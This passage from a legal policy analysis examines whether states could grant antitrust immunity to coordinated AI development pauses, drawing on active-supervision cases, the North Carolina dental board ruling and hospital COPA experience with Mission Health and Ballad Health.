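The Regulatory Review's *Navigating the Terrain of Antitrust Oversight and State Regulation* (2015) describes concerns that the guidance intrudes on state sovereignty. Chief Justice Rehnquist had raised a similar objection in *Ticor*, arguing that judges cannot decide whether a state was active enough without judging how well it regulates. The objection has some force, but courts that avoided that judgment would have to accept an official's signature as proof of review.

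In 2017 the FTC challenged a rule on appraisal fees made by Louisiana's real estate appraisers board. The governor then ordered the commissioner of administration to review the board's rules on fees. According to NCBarBlog's *Recent Guidance On the 'State Supervision' Requirement*, the commissioner approved a reissued version in a three-sentence order that cited "careful consideration". The FTC found this inadequate. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the FTC saw no evidence of substantive analysis, and the commissioner's general counsel had disclaimed any power to disapprove the rule after it was published for comment.

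In Georgia, dental board members sued by SmileDirectClub produced a "Certification of Active Supervision" signed by the governor. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case, because only discovery could show whether the board had given the governor all the relevant information and whether he had meaningfully reviewed it.

A statute can also undermine supervision by presuming approval after a deadline. NAAG, the attorneys general's association, describes a 2017 Montana law that presumes a licensing board's action is approved if the supervisor issues no written decision within 30 days. Opponents can rebut the presumption, but the arrangement resembles the system the Court rejected in *Ticor*. A Maryland law from the same year is safer because a health board cannot carry out an action sent for review until the reviewing office has issued a written decision. A similar rule for AI agreements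 would give developers a reason to press officials for a decision instead of waiting for the deadline to pass.

### What would officials examine in a pause?

Most of the supervision cases concern prices, so the evidence consists of costs and profits. To supervise a pause, officials would need a different record. Majoras explained that the facts officials need depend partly on the standards in the statute. If the legislature allowed pauses for models that could cause catastrophic harm, the Office would have to find out whether the models in question could do so.

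| Term of the agreement | What officials would ask | What they would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Does the test measure a danger the legislature had in mind, and is the failing score reasonable? | The test's design, and how earlier models scored |
| Test result | Did the model really fail? | Full results, and a repeat of at least some of the test |
| Scope | Which other models stop, and are they similar enough to share the danger? | Capabilities of each developer's current and planned models |
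| Duration | How long will the precautions take to develop? | The developers' research plans and progress reports |
| Exit conditions | Who decides that work can resume, and could one rival keep the others waiting? | The safety thresholds and the results of new tests |
| Side effects | Will prices rise, or newcomers find it harder to enter? | Prices, release plans, and evidence from customers and outside developers |

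In a hypothetical case, four developers agree to hold back all new models for a year after one model gives useful help with a biological weapon in a test. The Office repeats part of the test and confirms the failure. It finds that two of the other developers' planned models are small coding systems with little knowledge of biology, and that the proposed safeguards should take about four months to build. It approves a four-month pause that exempts the coding systems and explains why in writing.

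Changing the terms in this way would be strong evidence that the pause was the state's own decision. Majoras cited a court that found active supervision of an Oklahoma utility after officials held hearings and authorized a different rate from the one the utility proposed. But officials should not have to change a good agreement to show that they reviewed it. O'Connor observed in *Ticor* that the more reasonable a filing is, the less a state has to do beyond checking it against the statute. The Office's written reasons would matter more if it approved a pause unchanged.

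State officials should ask how the agreement affects prices and the entry of new companies, as in the last row of the table, because the answers can expose terms that do nothing for safety. For example, a rule that exempted the leading company's next model, or that kept new companies out after the danger had passed, would more likely serve the companies in the agreement than the state. The state could still lawfully approve a pause that raised prices, since courts do not require its policy to be efficient.

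### Could existing state agencies do this work?

The emergency agencies that receive incident reports in California and Illinois mainly prepare for and respond to disasters. New York put its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which examines banks and insurers, so its staff are used to reading companies' confidential records. But that experience would not help them judge whether a test of an AI model's biological knowledge predicts real danger.

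These agencies would also lack information. Present laws require reports and summaries, but officials reviewing a pause would also need the test results themselves, access to the models and details of what each developer planned to release. When the *Ticor* case returned to the appeals court, the judges concluded that a state "could not meaningfully examine the rates proposed" because it had never obtained the necessary information. An AI office that saw only the developers' summaries would have the same problem, as did the Kentucky employee, who heard general reasons for rate increases at the movers' meetings but did not obtain the movers' actual costs.

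A court would look at what the officials did. A larger budget would help, but money and staff do not decide the legal question. *Ticor* held that a staffed and funded program is not enough, and the FTC declined to count Kentucky's one-person staff against the state because the evidence on staffing was inconclusive.

The workload might be manageable. Few companies train frontier models, so a state office would probably review only a handful of agreements, though each would require difficult technical work. The office could hire outside evaluators to run the tests, and under *Ticor* it might need to repeat only a sample of them. But an official would still have to make the decision and understand the evaluators' findings well enough to question them. The office would also be wise to use evaluators whom the developers had not chosen or paid, since it would otherwise have no independent way to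 check the developers' claims.

Public hearings could make up for some of the missing expertise. Majoras described notice, hearings and written decisions as ways to give officials facts that contradict the applicants' case. The Kentucky movers had argued that hearings were pointless because families who move only occasionally would not attend, but she answered that other groups might. A pause would have obvious opponents, including business customers and developers outside the agreement, and some of them would know enough to dispute the test.

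### When there is no time for a review

A dangerous capability may require a pause within hours, but careful review takes weeks. If a test on Friday showed that a model could break into power companies' computers, its developer would want rivals to hold back similar models that weekend. Montana's title-insurance filing shows the risk of approving first and collecting the evidence later.

In some emergencies, the developers would not need to agree. Each could stop independently, or the state could order all of them to stop if the legislature had given it that power. As in the Berkeley rent case, the developers would not need immunity while a state order lasted. They could use that time to submit a longer agreement for review.

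The Office could also do most of its work before the emergency. It could review a standing agreement that specified the test, the failing score, the models covered and a maximum duration. A failed test would then put into effect a decision the state had already made. This resembles the fixed formulas that the Supreme Court said in *324 Liquor* and *Ticor* might be acceptable. The arrangement would work best if the trigger left the companies no discretion. If they had to vote on whether a result was "serious", the Office would not have reviewed the decision that triggered the agreement.

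Some dangers will not match any approved test, so the Office might have to issue a provisional approval within a day. Officials could look at the main result, approve a pause of a week or two and give brief written reasons. The approval would expire unless a fuller review followed. This is better than what Montana did, because officials would examine some evidence first and the restraint would end if they did nothing more. However, the Supreme Court has not ruled on such a procedure in its active-supervision decisions, and developers could not rely on *Ticor*'s remark about infrequent lapses if every pause began this way. A state order would be safer for developers during those first days.

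### Reviewing secret evidence

Courts and the FTC look favorably on public hearings and written reasons, but much of the evidence would be confidential. The results of a biological test might help someone build a weapon, and release plans are trade secrets that rivals should not exchange.

The four minimum requirements do not require supervision to be public. The Office could collect each developer's data separately, keep the sensitive parts under seal and publish a decision that explains its reasoning without the dangerous details. If a subscriber sued, the judge could read the full record under a protective order. The published decision would still help the developers, although a heavily redacted one is less likely to persuade a judge to dismiss a case early.

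Secrecy would also weaken hearings as a check, since opponents cannot dispute results they have not seen. The state could give vetted outside experts access to the sealed record and assign one of them to argue against the pause. This would partly replace open criticism and leave evidence that officials had heard the other side.

Secrecy toward the Office would be much harder to defend. If a developer redacted its test results before submitting them, officials could not assess the substance of the pause. If a developer concealed a favorable retest to keep a rival's model off the market, a court could find that the state had never reviewed the facts behind the pause. Every participant could then lose immunity, including those that had disclosed everything.

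## Can a board that includes AI companies do the supervising?

Most of the people best able to judge whether a frontier model has failed a safety test work for the companies that build such models. A state that lacks expertise might want some of them on the board that approves a pause. States have long put practitioners on medical, dental and other licensing boards, and most courts treated those boards as part of the state for antitrust purposes until the Supreme Court rejected that view in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the dispute over teeth whitening.

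### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

North Carolina's dental board had eight members. The state's dentists elected six practicing dentists, hygienists elected the seventh member, and the governor appointed a consumer as the eighth. No public official could remove an elected member.

Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and most of the board's members earned substantial fees from it. By 2003, people without dental licenses were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mainly about the low prices, and few mentioned any danger to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of an investigation, and the hygienist and the consumer member took no part. The board's chief operations officer said it was "going forth to do battle".

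State law did not say whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry. The board could have proposed a rule, which an independent state commission would have had to approve, or asked a court for an injunction. Instead, starting in 2006, it sent at least 47 official letters telling non-dentists who whitened teeth, and their suppliers, to stop. Many of the letters warned that practicing dentistry without a license was a crime. The board also suggested that mall operators expel whitening kiosks. The non-dentists stopped offering the service.

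The FTC charged the board with illegally excluding competitors. It rejected the board's safety defense, citing "a wealth of evidence" that non-dentists could whiten teeth safely. The board also claimed immunity as a state agency, but it did not claim that anyone had supervised its campaign.

The Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion held that a state board needs active supervision if "a controlling number of decisionmakers are active market participants" in the occupation it regulates. He reasoned that such a board resembles a trade association, whatever the state calls it. He did not accuse the dentists of bad faith, because people with two loyalties may not notice which one they are acting on. Since *Omni*, courts have refused to treat a decision-maker's motives as grounds for withdrawing immunity. Kennedy thought this made it more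 important to examine the board's structure at the outset.

The dental board imposed the restraint itself, whereas an AI board would approve an agreement that developers had written. If the developers' employees controlled the board, its approval would be another private decision, and a disinterested official would have to review it. The Court's separate ban on supervisors who are active market participants does not repeat the words "controlling number". It is therefore unclear whether a supervising board could have even one voting member from a frontier developer, and a cautious legislature would exclude such members.

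### Alito's dissent

Justice Alito, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, wrote that the board was a state agency and therefore exempt under *Parker*, and "that is the end of the matter". States had put practitioners on medical and dental boards before Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, and he doubted that Congress meant to interfere with that practice. He also found it odd to give a state agency less protection than a city, which needs no supervision even though it is not sovereign.

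Justice Alito's best argument in dissent comes from *Parker*. Raisin growers had shaped that program at every stage, yet the Court never asked whether they had captured the state's regulators. But the majority's rule is easier to reconcile with *Parker* than he allowed, because a public commission could overrule the growers. North Carolina had no such check on the dentists' letters.

Alito also predicted confusion. He asked whether a "controlling number" had to be a majority, or whether a minority might control a board by voting together, blocking decisions or holding the chair. He asked whether a dentist who stopped practicing while on the board and returned to practice afterward would count as an active market participant, and whether an orthodontist who never whitened teeth would. He also asked why courts should look only at members' occupations when an industry can capture its regulator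 in many other ways.

### How the FTC's staff answered

FTC staff read both terms broadly in their October 2015 guidance. According to the National Law Review, they count as an active market participant any board member who is licensed by the board or provides a service it has authority to regulate. An orthodontist on a dental board therefore counts even in a dispute about teeth whitening. Members still count if they temporarily stop practicing, or if the governor appointed them instead of their colleagues electing them.

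The staff also decided that a minority of members can control a board. In one of their examples, a board has three electricians and four other members, and a new rule needs five votes. At least one electrician must agree to every new rule, so the electricians have a veto and the board needs supervision. Similarly, if an AI board had four employees of AI developers and five outsiders, and approvals needed six votes, the outsiders could not approve a pause alone. The employees could refuse to approve one until its terms suited their companies.

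The staff would also consider how a board works in practice, such as whether the other members habitually defer to the practitioners. Their guidance does not bind the commission or the courts, as the law firm Venable notes in *Antitrust Immunity for State Licensing Boards*, and some judges have given more weight to how members are appointed. NAAG describes a Pennsylvania case in which an unlicensed auctioneer challenged the state board that had penalized him. The court upheld the penalty and distinguished the dental case partly because the governor had appointed the auctioneers on the board. But the board had also applied an explicit statute after a full hearing, so the decision offers only weak support for a board that invents its own policy.

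### What happened to other boards

The 2015 ruling prompted a series of lawsuits. Boards won many of the early ones, though not always on immunity grounds. The longest disputes usually involved a new kind of business whose established competitors sat on the board.

Teladoc, which offers remote medical consultations, sued the Texas Medical Board in April 2015 over rules that required a doctor to examine a patient in person before treatment. Most of the board's members were practicing physicians. The board argued that the state supervised it through the legislature, administrative hearings and the courts, but in December a federal judge found these checks too limited. The board appealed. The American Medical Association and the Texas Medical Association supported the board, according to The Hospitalist, while the Justice Department and the FTC opposed it. The board later dropped the appeal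 and negotiated. The legislature removed the requirement in May 2017, and Teladoc withdrew its suit that November, as Semko (2017) recounts in *Teladoc Antitrust Litigation Reaches the End of the Road*.

So no appeals court decided whether a state judge's power to overturn a board counts as supervision. Volokh argues in *Antitrust Immunity, State Administrative Law, and the Nature of the State* that it usually does not. Judges ordinarily ask whether an agency stayed within its authority and gave adequate reasons, but they leave the choice among reasonable policies to the agency, so they have not made the decision themselves. Volokh would accept a ruling as supervision if the state court had actually reviewed the merits without deference and upheld the restraint. But developers could not rely on the mere possibility of a state-court challenge to their pause.

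Seven of the ten members of Louisiana's appraisers board were appraisers, according to the National Association of Realtors. The board required appraisal management companies, which hire appraisers for lenders, to pay at least the median fees in surveys it had commissioned. After the state's brief review of the rule failed to satisfy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the board tried to take its immunity claim to the Supreme Court, which declined in April 2021 to hear the case. The board settled shortly before the FTC's administrative trial. The FTC's final order required the board to rescind the rule and barred it from setting fees.

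SmileDirectClub sold clear plastic teeth aligners by mail, using digital scans that its technicians made in its shops. It fought dental boards in at least three states:

- **Georgia.** Nine of the board's eleven members were practicing dentists. The board voted to require a dentist to be in the building during a scan, and the governor signed the certificate of supervision that the trial judge declined to accept at face value. A federal appeals panel agreed with the judge in *SmileDirectClub v. Battle* (2020), holding that the governor's legal power to review the rule did not prove that he had used it. The full court vacated that opinion and in 2021 dismissed the appeal as premature, without deciding whether the board was immune.
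- **Alabama.** Six dentists and a hygienist made up the board, which also required a dentist on site. SmileDirect settled its own suit in August 2021, according to Perlman (2021), in *SmileDirect Settles Case Over Alabama Dental Board Rules*. The next month the Federal Trade Commission announced a separate complaint, and its final order forbids the board to impede remote aligner treatment.
- **California.** SmileDirect alleged that members and employees of the dental board had used raids and unfounded investigations to drive it out. Eight of the fifteen members were practicing dentists, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived part of the antitrust claim in *Sulitzer v. Tippins* (2022). That October the company was still pressing for a trial, according to Davis (2022), in *SmileDirect Opposes Dental Board’s Attempt to Delay Trial*.

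SmileDirect's litigation shows how long these disputes can last. Georgia's board voted for its rule in January 2018, and more than three years later the courts had still not settled whether the board was immune. SmileDirect went out of business in December 2023, though its failure had several causes. A small AI developer that objected to a pause might face a similar wait in court.

### How the states responded

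The dental board was typical in being controlled by the profession it regulated. *Cartels by Another Name* (Edlin and Haw, 2014), published a year before the ruling, found that practitioners held a majority on 90 percent of Florida's 41 occupational licensing boards and 93 percent of Tennessee's 46. Haw, writing as Allensworth, later examined all 1,790 licensing boards in the country for *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) and found that license-holders controlled nearly all of them.

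Edlin and Haw predicted that states could respond by supervising the boards, giving practitioners fewer seats, or moving the decisions into the legislature or another sovereign branch. Several states chose supervision. Besides the Maryland and Montana laws, NAAG describes a Mississippi commission of the governor, the secretary of state and the attorney general, which can approve, reject or amend the boards' rules. Ohio assigned supervision to an office under the governor, which must reject a board's action if the stated policy is a pretext for anticompetitive conduct. In Tennessee, the head of the department that houses a board reviews its decisions, but must appoint a substitute if he or she belongs to the profession the board regulates.

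Few states seem to have tried the second option. In *Guardians or Gatekeepers?*, the Pacific Legal Foundation, which sues licensing boards, reports that no state had reduced practitioners' control of its dental board in the decade after the ruling. On average, dentists and other dental workers held about 85 percent of the seats. The Supreme Court held that boards of practitioners need supervision before they can claim immunity. It did not forbid such boards, and a board that never restrains competition unreasonably does not need immunity, so the foundation goes too far in concluding that almost every state is violating the Court's standards.

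### Five possible supervisors for an AI pause

The table applies the Court's rule to five bodies that a state might ask to approve a coordinated pause. One is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

| Supervisor | Who controls it | Could its approval give a pause immunity? |
|---|---|---|
| Board of developers' employees | The frontier developers | No, unless a disinterested state official reviews each approval |
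| Board of academics with industry grants or shares | The academics, who may have a financial interest | Uncertain, and less likely the larger the interest |
| Licensed verification organization that developers pay | Its private managers | No, but a state official could use its findings |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | No, but it could draft the agreement |
| State department that consults experts | State officials | Yes, if the officials make the decision themselves |

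A board of developers' employees would have the same problem as the dental board. Adding a few members of the public would not help if the employees kept a majority or a veto. The state also could not solve the problem by choosing employees of companies outside the agreement, because they would still work in the market for frontier models and might vote to keep a rival's model off it.

The academics are the hardest case. The FTC staff's definition may not cover a professor who holds shares in a frontier developer, because the professor does not train or sell models. But Kennedy was concerned about private incentives, and Volokh reads the ruling as a test of financial disinterest. On that reading, a large shareholding should matter more than a job title. The effect of a research grant is less clear. A small grant that ended years ago gives a professor little reason to favor the donor, but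 a professor whose laboratory depends on one company for computing power might lose the laboratory by voting against that company. A state could avoid most of this uncertainty by requiring members to sell their shares, disclose their grants and stay out of decisions that affect their funders.

An engineer at a company that supplies chips to AI developers does not participate in the market for models, but a long pause could reduce the employer's sales. Alito's question about the scope of the market has no settled answer, so excluding suppliers too would be safer.

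A verification organization is a private company, and a state license would not make its staff the state officials *Patrick* requires, even if it trains no models and its managers are honest and highly skilled. The state could still use it as an outside evaluator, although its dependence on developers' fees would give a plaintiff reason to doubt its findings.

The Frontier Model Forum would not qualify as a supervisor because it is an association of the companies whose agreement needs review. Kennedy justified requiring supervision of the dental board by comparing the board to a trade association, and the Forum is one. The Forum could still propose terms to a public body, as the raisin growers did.

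A state department is the safest choice of supervisor, and it could consult anyone, including developers' employees. But if the department approved every recommendation of an industry panel without its own analysis, a court could find that the panel was making the decisions. The department's written decision should therefore explain why it accepted or rejected the panel's advice, and the panel should have no power to block an approval.

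### Expertise or independence?

The case for giving industry experts a vote is stronger in AI than in dentistry. Alito observed that a dental board of accountants would be less likely to favor dentists but would know little about dentistry. A state could at least hire retired dentists or dental professors, whereas much of the knowledge about unreleased frontier models exists only inside the companies that train them. Outsiders may not know how to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities. An official without inside knowledge might approve a useless pause or reject a necessary one. Kennedy himself accepted that states may see substantial benefits in staffing their agencies with technical experts.

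The threat of lawsuits may also keep good people from serving. Wilson, Watson and Batalden (2022) count more than a dozen antitrust suits against boards and their members in ten states between 2015 and 2017, and warn that personal liability for triple damages could discourage practitioners from serving. The Supreme Court left open whether board members might be immune from damages and noted that states can agree to pay for members' legal defense and any damages. In the Georgia case, the trial judge dismissed the damages claims against the members but let the antitrust claim continue.

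The argument for an independent board draws on the teeth-whitening case. The dentists may have believed they were protecting patients, but the complaints they acted on were mostly about price, and the FTC found little evidence of danger. An AI developer's employee on the board could have a much larger stake in a vote. A pause might both protect the public and stop a rival from releasing a better model first, and the employee might not know which reason decided their vote.

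Confidentiality is another reason to keep developers off the board. Board members would need to see every participant's test results and release plans. A voting member from one company would either see its rivals' confidential information or vote without the evidence.

On balance, a state should choose voting members for their independence, because it can get expertise in other ways. Developers' engineers can explain a test, answer questions in writing and criticize a draft decision without voting on it. The state can also hire former engineers who have sold their shares, although it may struggle to match the industry's pay. This arrangement would be slower than letting the engineers decide, and officials would still depend on the companies for much of their information.

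The problem of capture, which Alito thought the majority had ignored, would also remain. An official who owns no shares but hopes to work for a frontier developer next year is not an active market participant under the FTC staff's definition. To prevent that conflict, a legislature would need its own rule on what officials may do after they leave office.

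## What happened when states licensed hospitals to stop competing?

An independent supervisor can still do the job badly, and the longest record of states doing this kind of supervision comes from hospitals. Some states have offered competing hospitals a certificate of public advantage (COPA), which lets them merge or cooperate under state oversight and is meant to shield them from antitrust law. Chun, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Substitutes for Federal Antitrust*, count 25 states that have passed COPA laws, starting with Wisconsin in 1991, and 19 that still had one in 2024. Hospitals have used these laws to complete ten mergers that would otherwise have needed federal review.

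### How hospitals get a certificate

The legislature first passes a statute that puts an agency in charge of approving and supervising mergers. Hospitals then apply, often arguing that one of them would close without the merger. The agency hears from the public and decides whether the merger's benefits are likely to outweigh the harm from lost competition. Agencies sometimes use economic models for this, but Chun and colleagues found that they more often rely on public comments and consultations.

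If the agency approves the merger, it attaches binding conditions. Every COPA so far has limited either price growth or operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating costs), and none has required the hospitals to sell any assets. The agency monitors the merged company through regular reports, audits and outside reviewers. If the company breaks the conditions, the state can withdraw the certificate, which ends the company's protection from antitrust law. Some certificates expire or come up for renegotiation, while others have no end date.

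Louisiana took less than three months to approve a hospital merger in New Orleans. LCMC Health, a nonprofit hospital system, applied on October 10, 2022 to buy three hospitals from HCA Healthcare, a national for-profit chain. Louisiana's Department of Justice held a public hearing on December 8 and granted the COPA on December 28, and the companies completed the sale on January 1, 2023. The department can revoke the certificate if it finds that the deal is not lowering costs or improving access or quality.

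The companies had not notified the federal government, although the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to a large acquisition to file a notice with the federal antitrust agencies and then wait 30 days. LCMC said the FTC had warned it of a penalty of at least $46,517 a day, according to Fierce Healthcare's *LCMC Health petitions courts to toss FTC review*. In April 2023 the FTC sued to stop LCMC from proceeding with the merger until it had filed. The agency did not dispute that the purchase met the tests for state-action immunity, as the hospitals pointed out in LCMC Health's *Reply in Support of Respondents' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023). It argued only that the duty to notify applied anyway.

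The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order & Reasons* (2023) was the first decision on whether a purchase exempt from the federal antitrust laws is also exempt from their notification rule. Judge Lance Africk held that it is and ruled for the hospitals. The FTC had cited the Supreme Court's statement that immunity is disfavored. Africk answered that the Court was trying to protect the states' freedom of action, and that Louisiana's legislature had expressly stated its intent to grant "state action immunity". That reasoning would help a state AI law that was equally explicit.

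The ruling's effects extend beyond health care, according to Morgan Lewis' *District Court Hospital Merger Is Exempt from HSR Filing* (2023). But it is one trial judge's decision, and a lawyer interviewed for Fierce Healthcare's *Federal judge sides with LCMC Health, Louisiana over FTC's challenge* cautioned that it rested partly on the terms of Louisiana's certificate. AI developers would not need the notification ruling for a pause, because a pause involves no acquisition. The ruling would matter if a state approved a merger between two developers, since the federal agencies might learn of the merger only after it was complete.

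### Mission Health

Asheville, North Carolina, had two private general hospitals in the early 1990s, Memorial Mission and St. Joseph's. They received a COPA in 1995 after arguing that St. Joseph's was financially weak and that the region might lose the hospital's services.

The state tried to hold down Mission's prices indirectly. A price is a cost plus a margin, so the state capped the growth of Mission's costs per patient and capped its operating margin by comparison with similar hospitals. A third cap limited how many of the area's doctors Mission could employ.

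In a 2011 report for the state, the economist Greg Vistnes explained how Mission could obey these caps and still profit from its monopoly. The cost cap applied to an average across inpatient and outpatient care. Suppose, to simplify, that a hospital treats 100 inpatients at a cost of $10,000 each and 100 outpatients at $1,000 each, for an average of $5,500. If it adds another 100 outpatients, the average falls to $4,000. The hospital could then let its inpatient costs rise to $14,500 each without exceeding the original average. The margin cap covered the whole company, so Mission could earn more in Asheville if it earned less at hospitals elsewhere. Vistnes described these incentives but did not show that Mission had acted on them.

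North Carolina's legislature repealed the COPA law in 2015, and state oversight of Mission ended the following year. The two hospitals had long since merged, so the repeal removed the caps without bringing back a competitor. In 2019 HCA bought Mission for about $1.5 billion. In *House passes Ballad Health monopoly appeal, heeds some of the FTC's advice*, the Manchester Times attributes the sale to the repeal, arguing that an unregulated monopoly was more attractive to buyers. That is plausible, although hospitals are also sold for other reasons.

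In 2023 the state's attorney general sued HCA, alleging that it had broken promises about emergency and cancer care at Mission. HCA denied the allegation. North Carolina Health News' *92 new hospital beds up for grabs amid anger at HCA* (2026) reports that by August 2026, three decades after the merger, Mission and three outside hospital systems were competing for state permission to open 92 new beds in the region, amid public anger at HCA and distrust of the regulators. The COPA is not to blame for all of that anger, some of which concerns how HCA has run the hospital, but the merger left patients in Asheville with few alternatives.

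### Ballad Health

Ballad Health, the largest hospital monopoly that any state has approved, operates 20 hospitals on both sides of the border between Tennessee and Virginia. Two rival systems, Mountain States Health Alliance and Wellmont Health System, merged to form it in 2018. Both states approved the merger over the FTC's objections because lawmakers wanted to keep rural hospitals from closing.

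Tennessee supervises Ballad much more closely than North Carolina supervised Mission. Tennessee's conditions fill more than 100 pages and cover prices, quality of care, access, medical education, building maintenance and the treatment of employees. Ballad must also reinvest the savings it expected from the merger in ways that benefit local residents, according to the Tennessee Department of Health's *TDH COPA Department Annual Report FY2025*. The department approves Ballad's spending plans and receives a report every year from a separate COPA monitor.

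KFF Health News, which has investigated Ballad for years, found that Ballad had largely succeeded in keeping its hospitals open, the main purpose of the merger. But it had also missed about three-fourths of the state's quality goals, including those for infections, deaths, emergency room waits and patient satisfaction. Medicare, the federal health program for older people, gives Ballad's flagship hospital in Johnson City one star out of five. Ballad has blamed the pandemic and a staff shortage for much of its poor performance. Both affected hospitals nationwide, so it is hard to tell from the scores alone how much of the decline came from the loss of competition.

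Ballad also promised a minimum amount of free and discounted care for poor patients. KFF Health News reported in 2023 that Ballad had fallen more than $100 million short over several years and that the states had waived the obligation. Ballad replied that more of its patients had gained Medicaid coverage and that it lost money treating them. If so, poor patients may have lost less than the shortfall suggests, but the states still did not enforce the minimum they had set.

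Tennessee has changed the terms several times. At first it barred Ballad from opposing competitors' applications for a certificate of need, the state permission needed to open a new hospital. It later dropped that condition, so Ballad may now oppose those applications.

Other changes were stricter. Quality originally made up 20 percent of Ballad's overall score, so Ballad could miss most of its quality targets and still score well. According to Paykamian's *State revises COPA terms governing Ballad*, revised terms announced in May 2025 raised the share to 40 percent and replaced the overall score with a pass or a fail. To give Ballad time to prepare, the state planned to start the new scoring with the fiscal year beginning that July and to assess the previous year in a narrative review. The Tennessee Department of Health (2025) said it had worked on the revision for more than a year so that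 the COPA would continue to benefit the public, but someone quoted by KFF Health News was less satisfied, saying, "We should be raising the bar."

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2414* (2026), which became law on May 18, ends Ballad's COPA on June 30, 2028. The attorney general will continue to supervise the limits on Ballad's prices for up to five more years, or until a new acute care hospital opens in the area. Everything else in the 100 pages will lapse. Legislators said the bill would strengthen accountability and help restore competition, according to Electric 94.9's *Subcommittee approves bill to terminate Ballad Health COPA agreement*.

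The FTC had opposed the COPA from the start, but it also warned against ending it this way. In a letter to a state representative, the FTC (2026) wrote that letting a COPA expire where no competitor exists may be "the worst possible outcome for patients". The hospitals would have avoided antitrust review when they merged, and would then also escape state supervision. State Senator Rusty Crowe replied that antitrust law would apply to Ballad again, as Healthcare Dive reported. That is correct, but the FTC had already said that courts find it hard to undo a merger once the companies have combined.

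The legislature followed part of the FTC's advice. The House added a clause that lets a new acute care hospital open in Ballad's area without a certificate of need once the COPA expires, and the Senate accepted it. A competitor still may not come, because a new hospital is expensive and acute care is often unprofitable. Virginia supervises Ballad under a separate agreement, which the Tennessee law does not end. In June 2026 a Virginia legislative commission reported that two of Ballad's rural hospitals there were at risk of closing, according to Electric 94.9's *Two rural Ballad Health hospitals at risk of closure* (2026).

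### What the price studies found

The FTC set out its general case against COPAs in a 2022 policy paper, which its five commissioners approved unanimously. By then nine states had approved hospital mergers under COPAs, according to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Releases Paper Opposing Certificates of Public Advantage for Health Care Transactions* (2022). The FTC argued that COPAs are hard to monitor over many years and often fail to prevent higher prices and worse care. It also described a pattern in which hospitals win approval by accepting conditions, then lobby to remove them because compliance is costly. The FTC has an interest in opposing COPAs, since they take away its power to block the mergers they cover, but academic studies support much of its case.

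*Certificates of Public Advantage and Hospital Mergers* (Garmon and Bhatt, 2022) studied four mergers that states had approved before 2015, including Mission's. It compared each merged hospital with a weighted combination of other hospitals in the same state to estimate what would have happened without the merger. It found that a well-designed COPA can hold prices down. But two of the four were badly designed, and those hospitals evaded the rules and raised prices while still under supervision. Three of the four COPAs later expired or were repealed after the hospitals lobbied against them. Prices then rose sharply, in some cases by as much as 45 percent relative to the comparison hospitals.

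Chun and colleagues studied seven later mergers, using data from 1996 to 2022. They compared these with 44 hospital mergers that had no such conditions, giving more weight to those that had reduced competition by a similar amount. In the four years after a COPA merger, prices were 7.3 percent lower than predicted from a control group of hospitals that had not merged. After an unregulated merger, they were 6 percent higher than predicted.

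The share of patients who died within 30 days rose by 0.8 percentage points after COPA mergers, from a baseline of 13.8 percent, and by 0.5 points after unregulated mergers. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, but COPA hospitals did significantly worse for heart attacks and heart failure.

| Study | While the COPA was in force | After the COPA ended |
|---|---|---|
| Garmon and Bhatt, four mergers | Prices contained under good designs; higher prices under two bad ones | Large price increases; worse care in the one merger with quality data |
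| Chun and colleagues, seven mergers | Prices 7.3 percent lower; death rate 0.8 points higher | Outside the study |

Chun and colleagues explain the deaths with a simple model. A hospital can attract patients by lowering its price or by improving its care. If the state caps the price at *p*, and basic treatment costs *c* per patient, the most profitable amount to spend on quality per patient is:

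*e* / (1 + *e*) × (*p* − *c*)

Here *e* measures how strongly patients respond to quality. If a 1 percent improvement brings in 1 percent more patients, *e* is 1. At that value, with a price cap of $10,000 and a basic cost of $6,000, the hospital would spend $2,000 per patient on quality. A merger lowers *e* because dissatisfied patients have fewer places to go. If *e* falls to 0.5, the hospital spends only $1,333. If the state also lowers the cap to $9,000, the hospital spends $1,000. The lower cap saves the patient $1,000, partly by reducing spending on care. The data fit this account, since deaths rose most at the COPA hospitals where prices fell most, and unregulated mergers showed no such pattern.

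Chun and colleagues estimate that COPAs save $551 million a year in spending but cost $575 million in the value of lost lives, and they conclude that COPAs are poor substitutes for antitrust enforcement. The totals are close but appear to use different baselines, with savings measured against unregulated mergers and deaths measured against no merger. If both were measured against no merger, the savings would fall to about $300 million and COPAs would look considerably worse. If both were measured against an unregulated merger, fewer deaths would be attributed to COPAs, and the savings might exceed the value of the lives lost.

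Hospitals would object to both baselines. They usually say that without the merger a hospital would have closed, but the control group consists of hospitals that stayed open. If St. Joseph's or a rural hospital in Tennessee would otherwise have closed, the study understates what the COPA achieved. But states often accept this argument without testing it, and a hospital that wants to merge has a reason to exaggerate its troubles. The FTC began its own study of Ballad in 2019 and had not finished it by April 2026, so Indiana did not have the results in October 2025, when it was considering an application from two hospitals in Terre Haute.

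### How a pause in AI would differ

A merger is much harder to undo than a pause. During Ballad's application, FTC staff warned that "prying apart an integrated system of 19 hospitals" would be difficult. AI developers who agreed to a coordinated pause would remain separate companies, each with its own researchers, computers and unfinished models, and could go back to competing soon after the state withdrew its approval. The state could therefore credibly threaten to withdraw it. Tennessee could not easily make that threat to Ballad, because revoking the certificate risked creating the unsupervised monopoly that the FTC feared.

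Some effects of a pause would last, though. Developers would still know what they had learned about one another's release plans. A small company with no product to sell might run out of money before the pause ended, leaving the larger ones with less competition. Like the hospitals, developers would also have an incentive to keep the protection and lobby against the conditions. They might ask for longer pauses with fewer inspections, and the officials who had opposed this at the start might have left by then.

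A larger difficulty is that AI safety is harder to measure than hospital prices or deaths. Hospital bills record what insurers pay, and Medicare's records show how many patients died, so researchers could detect a change of less than one percentage point in the death rate and estimate how much of it the merger caused. A pause that prevented a catastrophe would leave no such evidence and would afterward look much like a pause that had achieved nothing. The state would have to rely on indirect measures, such as scores on safety tests.

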